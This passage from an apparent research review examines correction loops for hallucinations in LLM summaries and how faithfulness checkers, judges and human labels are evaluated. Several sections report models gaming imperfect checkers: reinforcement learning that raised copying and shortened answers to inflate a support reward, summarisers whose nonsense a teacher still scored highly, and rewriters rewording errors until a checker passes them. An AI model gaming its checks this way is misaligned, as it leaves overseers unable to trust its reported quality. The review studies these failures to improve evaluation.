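| Correction with the MedAlign prompt | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Training on MedCat pairs | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Training on summaries written by clinicians nearly doubled the number of errors. Maynez and colleagues found the same problem with journalists' summaries of news. Self-correction without a detector didn't help overall. Training on corrected pairs produced the fewest errors, and clinicians rated the resulting summaries more relevant than those from the plain prompt (3.90 against 3.23 out of 5), so the model didn't avoid errors just by leaving things out. The revision prompt probably helped with relevance, since it included an instruction to add important missing information as well as fix errors.

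The paper highlights the results from the best detector for each method, which are 22 errors for correction and 15 for training. When both methods use MedCat, the counts are 25 and 15.

These counts are small. The clinicians' average ratings are all consistent with multiples of 1/40, which suggests that two clinicians rated about 20 summaries per method. If errors occur independently, the difference between 25 and 15 is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The drop from 29 to 15 is somewhat stronger evidence, at about 2.1 times. The results are in the same direction as SCRPO's, but on their own they wouldn't establish whether training is better than correction.

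After training on MedCat pairs, unsupported additions fell from 21 to 7, but there were still 8 contradictions. Correction with MedCat left just one contradiction, so the revisions used for training presumably fixed contradictions too, and it isn't clear why the trained model didn't learn from them. With so few errors, chance could be part of the answer. The result would otherwise fit a model that had inherited the detector's weakness, because a contradiction often uses terms that do appear in the notes. For example, a summary might give the wrong setting for a pacemaker that the patient really has.

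### How a checker's mistakes get into the model

Seethakantha and colleagues acknowledge that detector errors can carry over into preference training. The harm depends on whether the errors are random or systematic.

Suppose a checker reverses 20 of 100 similar pairs at random. The other 80 outweigh them, so training still moves the model in the right direction, but less strongly. Averaging over many documents helps in this case, as Hu and colleagues' explanation suggests. It doesn't help if the checker makes the same mistake every time, because the added documents repeat that mistake.

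A checker might catch invented numbers but never flag a summary for leaving out "in mice". If a draft summary of a mouse study contains the claim that a drug "shrank tumours by 40%", and the 40% is made up, the rewriter might change this to "shrinks tumours". The checker would find nothing wrong, so the rewrite would become the preferred summary in a training pair. Training on that pair would teach the model not to invent the number, but also to prefer an unqualified claim about a drug that nobody has tested on people.

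If both summaries in a training pair leave out "in mice", the model learns nothing about the omission from that pair and will probably go on making the same error. False alarms can also do harm. If a checker flags every conclusion the document doesn't state outright, the model will learn to avoid sound inferences, including simple arithmetic.

A loop that corrects summaries at the time of use misses the same errors, but its operator can replace the checker at any time. If a model has been trained on a bad checker's corrections, the model has to be retrained to undo the effects.

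A weak checker can miss a large share of errors. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of questions that a source only partly answers, compared a Claude Haiku judge with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. The measured rate of added claims in Haiku's answers was 0.25 with the Haiku judge and 0.56 with the Sonnet judge. For a Llama model's answers, the rates were 0.26 and 0.41. The larger gap for Haiku's answers could mean that the Haiku judge favours its own writing, but it could also come from differences in how Haiku and Llama write. Such a bias would be a particular problem for self-correction, where the same model writes and checks.

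Training can also take advantage of a checker that is mostly right. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models to answer questions from passages of text, with the share of supported sentences as the reward. A copied sentence is almost always supported. In one set of answers that people had labelled, 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of the sentences that the models wrote themselves. Let $s_c$ and $s_a$ be the shares of copied and self-written sentences that are supported, and let $\rho$ be the share of sentences that are copied. The reward is then

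$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

With the human labels, $s_c$ is 0.981 and $s_a$ is 0.878. Raising $\rho$ from 40% to 70% would increase the reward from about 0.92 to 0.95 without making the sentences the model writes itself any more reliable.

The models learned to copy. Reinforcement learning on this reward raised the copied share of Qwen3.5-9B's text from 38.8% to 72.8% and cut its answers from 74 words to 14. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 out of 100, but the share of expected short answers that appeared in the text fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

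DPO had a less extreme effect. Training on pairs in which the preferred answer had more supported sentences raised copying to 53.4% and shortened the answers to 56 words. When Pham and colleagues used pairs in which both answers copied about equally, copying still rose to 44.9%.

The task was answering questions, and copying is less of a problem in summaries, where a well-chosen sentence from the document can be useful. But the same incentive to copy exists whenever a checker picks the better summary. Part of SCRPO's gain could come from copying, even though the checker was Qwen itself and not MiniCheck. The human comparison suggests that any copying didn't make the summaries worse overall.

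Simple penalties didn't solve the problem in Pham and colleagues' experiments. A penalty for moving too far from the original model held copying at 39.2%, but refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7%. A penalty on copying made the model refuse 64.5% of the questions. Pham and colleagues got better results by rewarding only sentences that the model had written itself, that the passages supported, and that contained more information than the question. Across four models and five datasets, this cut the error rate of self-written sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%.

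Copying at least produces supported text, but a flawed scorer can also reward nonsense. *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a speech summariser that learned from a teacher model and sometimes produced repeated phrases or hallucinations that the teacher still scored highly. A further round of DPO, with GPT-4.1 choosing the better of two summaries, reduced the hallucinations. A different judge can therefore help correct some of these errors, though the model may then learn to make errors that the new judge misses.

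Bai and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained for too long against their preference model. The model began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. Making the labels less confident helped. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, it nearly always gave its choice a probability close to 100%, and limiting its probabilities to between 40 and 60% made the trained model's behaviour more robust. The GPT-4 procedure, as described, keeps a pair when GPT-4 lists no hallucinations and has no way to record that the verdict was uncertain.

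## Studies of the measures that score faithfulness

Most of the improvements reported in the last three sections are changes in an automatic score. If the score misses errors, or rises for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, a correction loop can look better than it is. Researchers test these measures by comparing them with human judgements of the same summaries, although the human judges often disagree with each other.

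### How the measures work

The oldest measures, such as ROUGE and BLEU, count the words and phrases that a summary shares with another text, usually a summary written by a person. They work badly for faithfulness because one wrong number barely changes the score, as in the earlier example of 50 and 49 seats, while a correct paraphrase can lower it a lot. For example, "The governing party took fifty seats" shares only one word with "Labour won 50 seats".

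An entailment model estimates the probability that one text implies another. Early versions learned mostly from pairs of single sentences, so they did poorly when given a whole article. SummaC gets around this by comparing every document sentence $d_i$ with every summary sentence $s_j$. In its simpler version, it keeps the best match for each summary sentence and averages the results:

$$\text{SummaC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_i \; e(d_i, s_j)$$

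Here $e(d_i, s_j)$ is the entailment score and $n$ is the number of summary sentences. A second version replaces the maximum with a small trained layer. In both versions, a claim can score badly if its support is spread over several sentences. For example, checking that Labour was twelve seats short of a majority requires combining its seat count with the size of the House.

MiniCheck estimates the probability that a passage supports a summary sentence. It splits long documents into chunks and uses the highest score from any chunk. Its training data consists of synthetic examples, including claims that need facts from several sentences. The model is small because checking takes many calls. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, checking a response with GPT-4 could easily cost ten times as much as writing it.

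Question-answering measures such as QuestEval work much like the consistency score in LongSumEval. They can identify a specific error, but only if one of the questions covers it.

A model judge is a general language model prompted to read a document and its summary, then rate the summary, give a verdict on each claim or choose between two summaries. It needs no special training and can also rate coverage or clarity. But its ratings depend on the wording of the prompt and often bunch near the top of the scale, as in Yuan and Zhang's experiment.

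### Agreement with human ratings

Nguyen and colleagues compared 14 older measures and several model judges with human ratings on seven datasets, in the same paper that introduced the LLM-ReSum loop. They measured agreement with *Kendall's tau*, which looks at every pair of items and asks whether the measure and the people put them in the same order. With $C$ pairs in the same order, $D$ in the opposite order and no ties,

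$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed rankings. Twelve systems make 66 pairs. If two rankings put 56 pairs in the same order and 10 in the opposite order, tau is (56 − 10)/66, or about 0.70.

These results are for accuracy. The vote takes the most common rating from three open models with 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, or the middle rating if all three differ.

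| Dataset | Best older measure | Vote of three models |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news) | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| QAGS (CNN news) | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| QAGS (XSum news) | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Reddit posts | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Government reports | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| arXiv papers | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Patents | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The vote did better on news and worse on everything else. (The paper gives 0.48 as the best older result on the CNN part of QAGS, but its own full results include a 0.57. For patents it leaves the best older result blank and counts the judges' whole tau as an improvement.)

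The high and low figures measure different things. Their significance levels suggest that the results for SummEval, arXiv, government reports and patents come from comparing whole summarisation systems by their average scores, while those for Reddit and QAGS come from comparing individual summaries. Ranking systems is easier because chance errors partly cancel in an average. A correction loop has to judge one summary at a time, so the 0.29 to 0.65 on Reddit and QAGS is a better guide to a judge's performance in a loop than the 0.84 on SummEval.

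The comparisons of systems are also small. The arXiv result comes from 12 systems and 17 papers. With 12 systems, two unrelated rankings will give a tau beyond ±0.43 about one time in twenty, so the vote's 0.40 isn't clearly better than chance. The 0.70 for SummaC's trained version is probably too high, since it is the best of about twenty scores on the same 12 systems. That version scored only 0.21 on government reports and 0 on patents. The patent results seem to compare just five systems, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes tau by 0.2.

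Nguyen and colleagues conclude that model judges perform poorly on very long documents, which they say average about 27,000 words. The paper's lengths are probably in characters, since it gives SummEval articles an average of 2,160 words, while Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, report 359 for the same dataset. If so, the very long documents averaged perhaps 4,500 words. The judges were small models, though, and the one with 32 billion parameters reached 0.66 on government reports when it judged alone, higher than any older measure.

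Word overlap can be a poor measure of faithfulness. BLEU had a tau of −0.61 on the arXiv papers and −0.80 on the patents, so systems with more overlap tended to be less accurate. But one version of ROUGE was among the best older measures on the same patents, where exact terms matter, and *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports that simple word overlap correlated well with human judgement. Word overlap probably works when faithful summaries stay close to the source's wording and fails when good summaries paraphrase.

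### How good checkers are now

A correction loop needs a yes-or-no judgment on whether each claim is supported, and the main test of such judgments is LLM-AggreFact. It combines 11 datasets in which people have labelled claims as supported or unsupported by a document, and ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) gives the standings as of 15 November 2026. The best published checker, nimble-v4-max, scores 79.5%, and the top five are within about a point of each other. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which their company sells, combines three models and also scores 79.5%.

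One of those three, a general-purpose frontier model, scored 79.6% by itself on a sample of about 3,000 claims. The full system scored 80.0%, a difference well within chance. Since such different checkers all score about the same, the labels may be part of what limits their scores. On ExpertQA, one of the 11 datasets, all the leading checkers score around 60%.

Balanced accuracy averages two rates that affect a correction loop differently. The combined system accepts 82% of supported claims and flags 77% of unsupported ones, while one of its component models accepts 89% and flags 67%. A loop that uses the combined system will therefore make more needless edits but leave fewer errors than one that uses the component model.

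Neither does well when errors are rare. One of the datasets has 558 claims from news summaries, of which 57 are unsupported. The combined system caught 33 of them and wrongly flagged 25 supported claims. Even if a rewriter repaired every flagged error, 24 unsupported claims would remain, and over 40% of its edits would be to supported claims.

The same problem affects checkers when they score a loop's results. Suppose a share $p$ of claims is unsupported, and the checker catches a share $c$ of those and keeps a share $k$ of the supported ones. The share it flags is

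$$f = p\,c + (1 - p)(1 - k)$$

The combined system averages $c = 0.77$ and $k = 0.82$. At these rates, a loop that lowers the true error rate from 6% to 4% reduces the flagged share only from about 21.5% to 20.4%, because most of the flags are false alarms. A loop that leaves the error rate at 6% but rewords the text so that $k$ rises to 0.84 reduces the flagged share to 19.7%, so it would seem to have done better than the loop that removed errors.

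Checkers also do much worse on some kinds of summary. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected 660 summaries by ten models, using articles for which existing detectors often disagreed. The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, and three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50 and 55%. Choosing cases this way was bound to produce low scores, because when two detectors disagree, one of them must be wrong. The result shows that detectors are unreliable on hard cases, but not how common those cases are.

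*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later reported much higher scores on FaithBench, with GPT-4o reaching 79.5% and the reasoning model o3-mini 84.0%. But the judges' prompts included human-labelled errors from other summaries of the same article, which a correction loop normally lacks. GPT-4o had scored 56% with a plain prompt, so seeing other models' errors evidently makes the same errors much easier to spot.

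### How far people agree

All of these scores treat the human labels as correct, but two careful annotators often give different labels. Bao and colleagues measured agreement among 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, using *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was sometimes as low as 0 before the annotators discussed their disagreements. Afterward, it was 0.68 when the choice was between acceptable and clearly unwanted content, and 0.58 when they could also call a case questionable.

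Some of this comes from missed errors and some from real ambiguity. In an example from Ding and colleagues, a summary says that a chemical plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The document dates the protests to 2007 but doesn't date the move, so whether the sentence is supported depends on what "in 2007" refers to. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) also found ambiguous and mislabelled items in fact-checking benchmarks, including the news datasets in LLM-AggreFact.

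Agreement varies a lot between studies. In *LongNovel* (2026), two researchers labelled errors in summaries of novels and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 to 1.00 depending on the type of error (1 is perfect agreement). In *LOOMSUM* (2026), three annotators rated claims from summaries of texts with tables, and all three gave the same rating 69 to 75% of the time. Their ratings were within one point of each other for only 75 to 81% of claims, so when they disagreed, it was usually by two points or more. These gaps seem to come more from one annotator seeing a problem that another missed than from some annotators being stricter than others.

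Hiring more people doesn't necessarily help. *Real-World Summarization* reports spending almost £800 on crowdworkers, only 24% of whom passed an attention check meant to be easy, though two language models passed it.

Strong models may now be right in many cases when they disagree with the labels. Atasoy and colleagues ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two older news benchmarks and had two adjudicators re-examine 141 cases where the models and the original label weren't unanimous. When the models agreed with each other but not with the label, the final decision favoured the models in 15 of 21 cases on one benchmark and 55 of 63 on the other. The two adjudicators agreed in 83 to 88% of cases.

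The adjudicators, however, saw the models' verdicts and explanations, and a fluent explanation can persuade someone to reject a sentence they would otherwise have accepted. For some unresolved cases, the models' verdicts also counted as votes. Nobody re-examined the cases where the models agreed with the original label, so any errors that both the annotators and the models missed remain.

People may also judge summaries more leniently than the definition of faithfulness, which fails a summary for a single unsupported sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators who give one verdict on a whole summary judge whether most of it is right. They had five language models score each sentence for faithfulness, then compared the human verdicts with the lowest sentence score and with the average. If annotators follow the strict definition, the lowest score should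 predict their verdicts better than the average does.

The average did better for all five models on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five models on the other two. Zhang and colleagues then looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models flagged the same sentence. A human reviewer found that 50% to 89% of those sentences were unsupported, depending on the benchmark.

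The evidence is weaker than it first appears. The highest figure, 89%, comes from HaluEval, whose "faithful" summaries are the ones that originally came with the news articles, so an error in them is more likely the original writer's than an annotator's. The lowest-score rule is also more sensitive to mistakes by the models, since a single false alarm makes the whole summary fail. Zhang and colleagues checked that the models' error rates were low enough for the comparison to be valid, but used only 25 summaries per benchmark.

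If the bias is real, the verdicts of a checker that passes summaries with a single error will match people's whole-summary labels better than those of a strict checker. Choosing a checker by how well it matches those labels could therefore favor one that misses errors a correction loop is supposed to remove. Labeling individual sentences or claims avoids most of this problem, though Zhang and colleagues found signs of the same leniency within sentences that contain several claims.

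### Scoring with the loop's own checker

Even a good measure becomes unreliable once the loop uses it to decide what to rewrite. For example, suppose 20 of 100 sentences are faulty, and a checker catches 14 of them but wrongly flags 13 of the other 80. It passes 73 sentences, so the score is 73%. The loop then rewrites the flagged sentences until they all pass, which raises the score to 100%. If every rewrite was a real repair, the true share of supported sentences has risen from 80% to 94%, but the score would also be 100% if the rewriter had only found wordings that the checker accepts and the true share were still 80%.

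Wadhwa and colleagues used MiniCheck both to pick out faulty sentences and as one of their measures of the result. They knew about the problem, and used this score only to compare methods that had MiniCheck in the loop. They also reported GPT-4's ratings, and the two measures disagree about how much the loop achieved. The table shows changes in the UltraChat summaries:

| Rewriter and method | Summaries that pass MiniCheck | GPT-4 rating (out of 5) |
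|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, all three steps | +21.3 points | −0.10 |
| GPT-4, no critique | +5.5 points | +0.27 |
| GPT-4, all three steps | +22.8 points | +0.21 |

By MiniCheck's score, adding a critique made GPT-4's corrections four times as effective. By GPT-4's ratings, it made no real difference. A likely explanation is that the critique tells the rewriter exactly which words to change in each sentence that MiniCheck flagged, so more of those sentences pass the second time, whether or not they had been wrong. With Llama 2, the pass rate rose just as much while GPT-4's rating fell. (AlignScore rose by a small 0.03, so not every outside measure agreed with GPT-4.)

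Comparing two such loops is also unreliable, because the loop that better satisfies the checker will score higher even if its summaries are no more faithful. Wan and colleagues avoided this problem by using language models to find the errors and keeping MiniCheck for the final scoring. Their gains of 4 to 8 points are therefore more convincing than the 20-point gains above.

A different checker may not be independent. Two checkers trained on similar examples can miss the same errors, and two prompts to one model are hardly independent at all. Using a different model can still change the results considerably. In Factored Verification, the critic's own count of errors fell much more than another model's count.

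### Judges that favour their own writing

Even a judge that plays no part in the loop can be biased if the same model wrote the text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng studied this with news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). GPT-4 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more often than chance, and tended to score them higher than other summaries that people considered equally good. Fine-tuning a model to recognise its own writing better made it favour that writing more.

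Language models used as judges may favour their own text because they find it predictable, rather than because they recognise it. Wataoka and colleagues, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), found that judges score text higher than people do when the text is predictable to the judge, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so the effect looks like favouritism. If so, a judge in a correction loop could also give a higher score to a rewrite by any other model with a similar style.

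A strong model may rate its own answers higher because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with checkable answers and found that much of strong models' preference for their own answers was justified, though they also tended to favor their own answers when those were wrong.

In Factored Verification, by contrast, GPT-4 and ChatGPT each found more unsupported sentences in their own drafts than in the other model's. This might be because general impressions of style have less influence when a model checks one sentence against one abstract than when it rates a whole summary, but two models are too few to tell.

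Self-preference is a problem when the model acting as judge also rewrote another model's draft, as when Wadhwa and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite Llama 2's summaries and then rate the change. If the judge wrote both the draft and the rewrite, any preference for its own style should apply to both and mostly cancel out.

The results of Wan and colleagues may include a case of self-preference. When GPT-4o rewrote the UltraChat summaries from a single prompt, the average rating it gave them rose from 3.8 to 4.0, while their MiniCheck score fell from 77.6 to 75.8. Self-preference could explain this pattern, but so could rewrites that improved the summaries while paraphrasing more freely, since MiniCheck might then wrongly flag more supported content. Telling these explanations apart would require human labels for the same summaries, to check whether GPT-4o misses more errors in its own text than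 in other models' text.

### Shorter, closer or vaguer

A score can also rise because the summary contains less. Suppose a document has 12 important points. The draft contains ten claims, eight of which are supported, and each supported claim covers one point. One loop removes only the two unsupported claims, while a more cautious loop also removes two supported claims that the checker flagged by mistake.

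| | Supported claims | Share supported | Important points covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 8 of 10 | 80% | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Careful loop | 8 of 8 | 100% | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| Cautious loop | 6 of 6 | 100% | 6 of 12 (50%) |

Both loops raise the share of supported claims from 80% to 100%, but the cautious loop also removes a quarter of the useful content, which only the last column shows. An evaluation that reports only the share of supported claims would give them the same score.

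The harmonic mean of the two columns, known as the F1 score, is 0.73 for the draft, 0.80 for the careful loop and 0.67 for the cautious one. By this measure, the cautious loop made the summary worse. But F1 gives errors and omissions equal weight, which isn't right for every reader. Someone summarising drug warnings might accept losing two true statements to remove two false ones. It is better to report both numbers and let readers decide.

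Measures that pass or fail a whole summary reward deletion even more. If each sentence independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a ten-sentence summary has a 60% chance of being entirely supported and a five-sentence summary has a 77% chance, even though each sentence is equally reliable in both. The human ratings of patent summaries that Nguyen and colleagues collected show a similar trade-off, with some of the shorter summaries scoring high on accuracy and low on coverage.

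Copying is harder to notice, because nothing goes missing. Text that repeats the document is nearly always supported, and checkers classify it as supported more easily. But they sometimes also accept unsupported text because it shares words with the document. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) analysed a checker's mistakes on LLM-AggreFact and found that errors caused by this overlap were the most common kind, occurring in 5.3% of all examples. A rewrite that borrows more of the document's wording can therefore score higher both because the checker wrongly flags fewer supported claims and because it misses more errors.

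A coverage measure can also miss detail lost to vagueness. A rewriter could change "Labour won 50 seats and National 49" to "Labour won slightly more seats than National", and then to "the result was close". Each version is supported and still mentions the result, so a judge that only checks which topics appear may find no loss. A more specific test would check for the number of seats Labour won, which only the first version gives.

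Making a claim vaguer is sometimes the right way to correct it. If a draft says that a drug cured 40% of patients and the document gives no figure, "some patients" may be the best correction available. Vagueness becomes a problem when the rewriter also replaces figures that the document does give with vaguer wording.

### What a sound evaluation needs

The most basic requirement is to keep the final test separate from whatever guided the rewriting. In *Chain of Summaries* (Brach, Koštáľ and Galke Poech, 2025), a loop finds questions that the current summary can't answer and rewrites it to include the missing information. The paper then tests the summary on questions that the loop didn't use. These results are for Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with source documents, and the scores measure how closely the answers match the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

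| Version of the summary | Guiding questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 1 round, 50 questions | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 5 rounds, 10 questions each | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 10 rounds, 1 question each | 0.56 | 0.58 |

With 50 questions in a single round, the score on the guiding questions more than doubled while the score on held-out questions fell. Someone who saw only the scores on the guiding questions would have called this a great success and chosen five rounds over ten, although ten worked better on the held-out questions.

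The held-out questions may not be fully separate from those used to choose a summary. The paper says in one place that a third set of questions decides which round's summary to use, but in another that it reports each summary's best round. If the held-out questions determined the best round, the held-out scores would be inflated. The measure also tests only whether useful information is in the summary, not whether everything in the summary is supported. For example, one summary in the paper includes the false claim that *The Hound of the Baskervilles* "features Holmes's return after death". The novel is set before his supposed death, and he returns in a later story. Questions about the rest of the summary would not reveal this error.

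For faithfulness, the equivalent is a checker that has no role in the loop and, if possible, comes from a different developer and was trained on different data. Researchers should also not have used it to choose the prompt, the number of rounds or the final version, because a measure used to pick the best of ten designs is part of the design process even if the loop never calls it.

Automatic scores disagree too much to be used alone, so people should also judge at least a sample of the claims. They shouldn't know whether a claim comes from the draft or the rewrite, or see a model's label before giving their own. Judging claims one by one makes it harder to excuse a single error in a good summary. At least two people should label each claim, with a separate label for claims that depend on outside knowledge. The study should report how often they agreed before any discussion.

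Detecting an improvement requires labeling many sentences when errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in unsupported sentences from 6% to 4%, a study needs about 1,900 sentences each from drafts and rewrites, if the sentences are independent. That is nearly 400 summaries of each kind. Comparing drafts and rewrites of the same documents reduces the labeling somewhat, because sentences that the loop left unchanged need only one label. Several of the human evaluations in the earlier sections used between 20 and 90 documents, which is enough to detect a large effect but not one of this size.

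The average should include every document, not only those whose first summary scored badly, since low scores tend to rise on a second measurement anyway. That includes documents where the correction loop left the summary unchanged, reached its limit on rounds, or produced no usable summary. Alongside faithfulness, studies should report coverage, summary length, and how much of the summaries' text is copied from the source.

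Finally, an evaluation should count repaired errors and new errors separately. Suppose that 100 drafts contain 20 unsupported claims. One loop repairs 7 and adds none, while another repairs 15 and adds 8. Both leave 13 unsupported claims, but the first loop needs a better checker and the second needs a more careful rewriter. A net count would also have shown no change in the New Zealand election summary, where the loop removed one false claim and added another.

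## What can be proved about a correction loop

When a loop stops with no hallucinations found, we can be certain only that its checker accepted the last version of the summary, which may still be faulty. The probability of a fault depends on how often the rewriter makes mistakes and how often the checker misses them, and basic probability theory gives the exact relationship.

### What "no hallucinations found" implies

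Call a summary clean if the document supports every statement in it, and faulty otherwise. Let $c$ be the probability that a rewrite is clean, $r$ the probability that the checker catches a faulty one, and $f$ the probability that it wrongly rejects a clean one. A rewrite is faulty and slips through with probability $(1-c)(1-r)$. It is clean and passes with probability $c(1-f)$. The faulty share among accepted summaries is therefore

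$$\frac{(1-c)(1-r)}{(1-c)(1-r) + c(1-f)}$$

Suppose $c = 0.6$, $r = 0.7$ and $f = 0.1$. These numbers are assumed, though the catch rate is close to that of the best current checkers on single claims. Out of 100 rewrites, 60 are clean, and the checker accepts 54 of them. It also accepts 12 of the 40 faulty ones, so 12 of the 66 accepted summaries, or about 18%, are faulty.

The formula is easier to remember in terms of odds. Before the check, the odds that a rewrite is faulty are 40 to 60. Acceptance multiplies them by $(1-r)/(1-f)$, which is a third here, so they become 12 to 54. A pass therefore lowers the odds of a fault only if $r$ is larger than $f$. If the rewriter makes any mistakes, a pass rules out error only when $r$ is 1.

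A pass from the same checker can also mean very different things for different documents. The table gives the faulty share among accepted summaries, with $f$ still at 0.1:

| Share of rewrites that are clean | Checker catches 50% | Catches 70% | Catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | 44% | 21% |
| 60% | 27% | 18% | 7% |
| 90% | 6% | 4% | 1% |

To calculate how likely it is that a summary that passes the checker is fully supported by its source, a developer needs both the checker's error rates from a benchmark and the rate at which the rewriter produces fully supported summaries of that kind of document.

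### More rounds

If the checker rejects a rewrite, the loop can try again. Assume for now that each attempt is a fresh one, independent of the others and with the same probabilities. The chance that the checker accepts any one attempt is 0.66, so the chance that it has accepted something within $N$ rounds is $1 - 0.34^N$. For 100 documents:

| Rounds allowed | Accepted | Clean | Faulty | Faulty share of accepted |
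|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 54 | 12 | 18% |
| 2 | 88 | 72 | 16 | 18% |
| 5 | 99.5 | 81.4 | 18.1 | 18% |

Five rounds raise the share of documents with an accepted summary from 66% to over 99%, but 18% of accepted summaries are still faulty, because every round adds clean and faulty summaries in the same proportion. If the five tries in the GPT-4 procedure worked like this, they would produce more training pairs without making the "hallucination-free" label more reliable.

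Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same result for any task where a model generates several candidates and an imperfect checker filters them. With $a$ for the probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and $s$ for the probability that it is accepted at all, the probability of ending up with a correct answer after $N$ tries is

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

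The bracket approaches 1 as $N$ grows, but $a/s$ is a ceiling that more sampling cannot raise. In the example, the ceiling is 0.54/0.66, or 82%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had made the same point in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* about programs that had to pass a set of tests. For some weaker models, the ceiling was lower than the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

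More rounds do help if the loop returns its last version whether or not the checker has accepted it. With one round, such a loop returns all 100 rewrites, 40 of them faulty. With five rounds, it returns between 18 and 19 faulty ones, because the checker eventually accepts a version for almost every document.

### When the attempts are not independent

Real documents differ in difficulty. Suppose that half are easy, with 90% of rewrites clean, and half are hard, with 30% clean. The average is still 60%, and after one round 18% of accepted summaries are still faulty. But the loop finishes most of the easy documents early, so later rounds consist mainly of hard ones, where 44% of accepted rewrites are faulty. After five rounds, 23% of all accepted summaries are faulty. Stroebl and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming problems, where those that needed more attempts tended to be harder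 and were more likely to end in a false pass. When they also penalized each false pass, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even with no penalty for computation.

Attempts on the same document can also repeat the same mistake. The model that misread the Mexican minister's 17 votes might well misread them in every rewrite and pass the claim every time. More rounds would not help with that document, although they may work well for others. If the 12 missed errors in the example came from 12 such documents, and the checker caught every other error, five rounds would lower the faulty share to about 12%, and more rounds could not lower it further.

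The catch rate $r$ can also depend on who wrote the text being checked. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave models wrong answers to questions about medical images without telling them who wrote each answer. The models were more likely to accept wrong answers they had written themselves, even after adjustment for how lenient each model was in general. So $r$ may be lower in self-correction than on a benchmark of other models' errors.

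A better writer can also make errors that are harder for the checker to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weak models tend to make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong ones produce coherent wrong answers that checkers accept. If a better model halves the rate of faulty rewrites from 40% to 20%, but the checker's catch rate on them falls from 70% to 30%, the faulty share among accepted summaries drops only from 18% to 16%.

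An obvious remedy is a second checker. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact probability that two models accept the same false claim. If they do so individually with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, it is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Two checkers that each miss 30% of errors would jointly miss 9% if they were independent. Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations among 15 open models, using classifiers that read the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those correlations, the two checkers would jointly miss 17% and 14% of errors, respectively. A second checker therefore helps considerably, but choosing it from another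 family adds little. Pairs from different families actually accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, pairs from the same family accepted fewer false claims.

Repeating the check with the same model can even increase the share of accepted rewrites that are faulty. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 40% of faulty rewrites on three calls out of four and always rejects the rest. A single call misses 30% of faulty rewrites, as before. A majority vote over many calls misses 40%, because it accepts all the plausible ones. It also accepts nearly all the clean rewrites instead of 90%, but the faulty share of accepted rewrites still rises from 18% to 21%. Iyengar's general condition for this is that voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. The condition held for real model judges on a set of maths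 problems but not on a set of science questions.

The result depends on the rule for combining the calls. If the loop accepted a rewrite only when all five calls passed it, the faulty share in this example would fall to about 10%, but the loop would reject 41% of clean rewrites.

### Rewriting until the checker is satisfied

In the cases so far, each attempt was a new draw. In most correction loops, the rewriter instead changes what the checker objected to, and it may keep an unsupported claim but reword it so that the checker accepts it.

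In the example, the checker flags 28 of the 40 faulty summaries. If the rewriter gets all 28 through the next check without damaging any clean summaries, the final faulty share is between 12% and 40%. It is 12% if every rewrite fixes the error and 40% if every rewrite only hides it. The checker's error rates on the original drafts aren't enough to determine where in this range the share falls.

New wording alone can get an error past a checker. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, took 80 passages and planted one change of meaning in each, such as "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent". In one version the rest of the passage stayed as it was. In another, a model reworded everything except the altered sentence. Four model judges had to decide whether each version preserved the meaning of the original. This is how often they wrongly approved it:

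| Judge | Only the planted change | Rest of the passage reworded | Reworded, judge given a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
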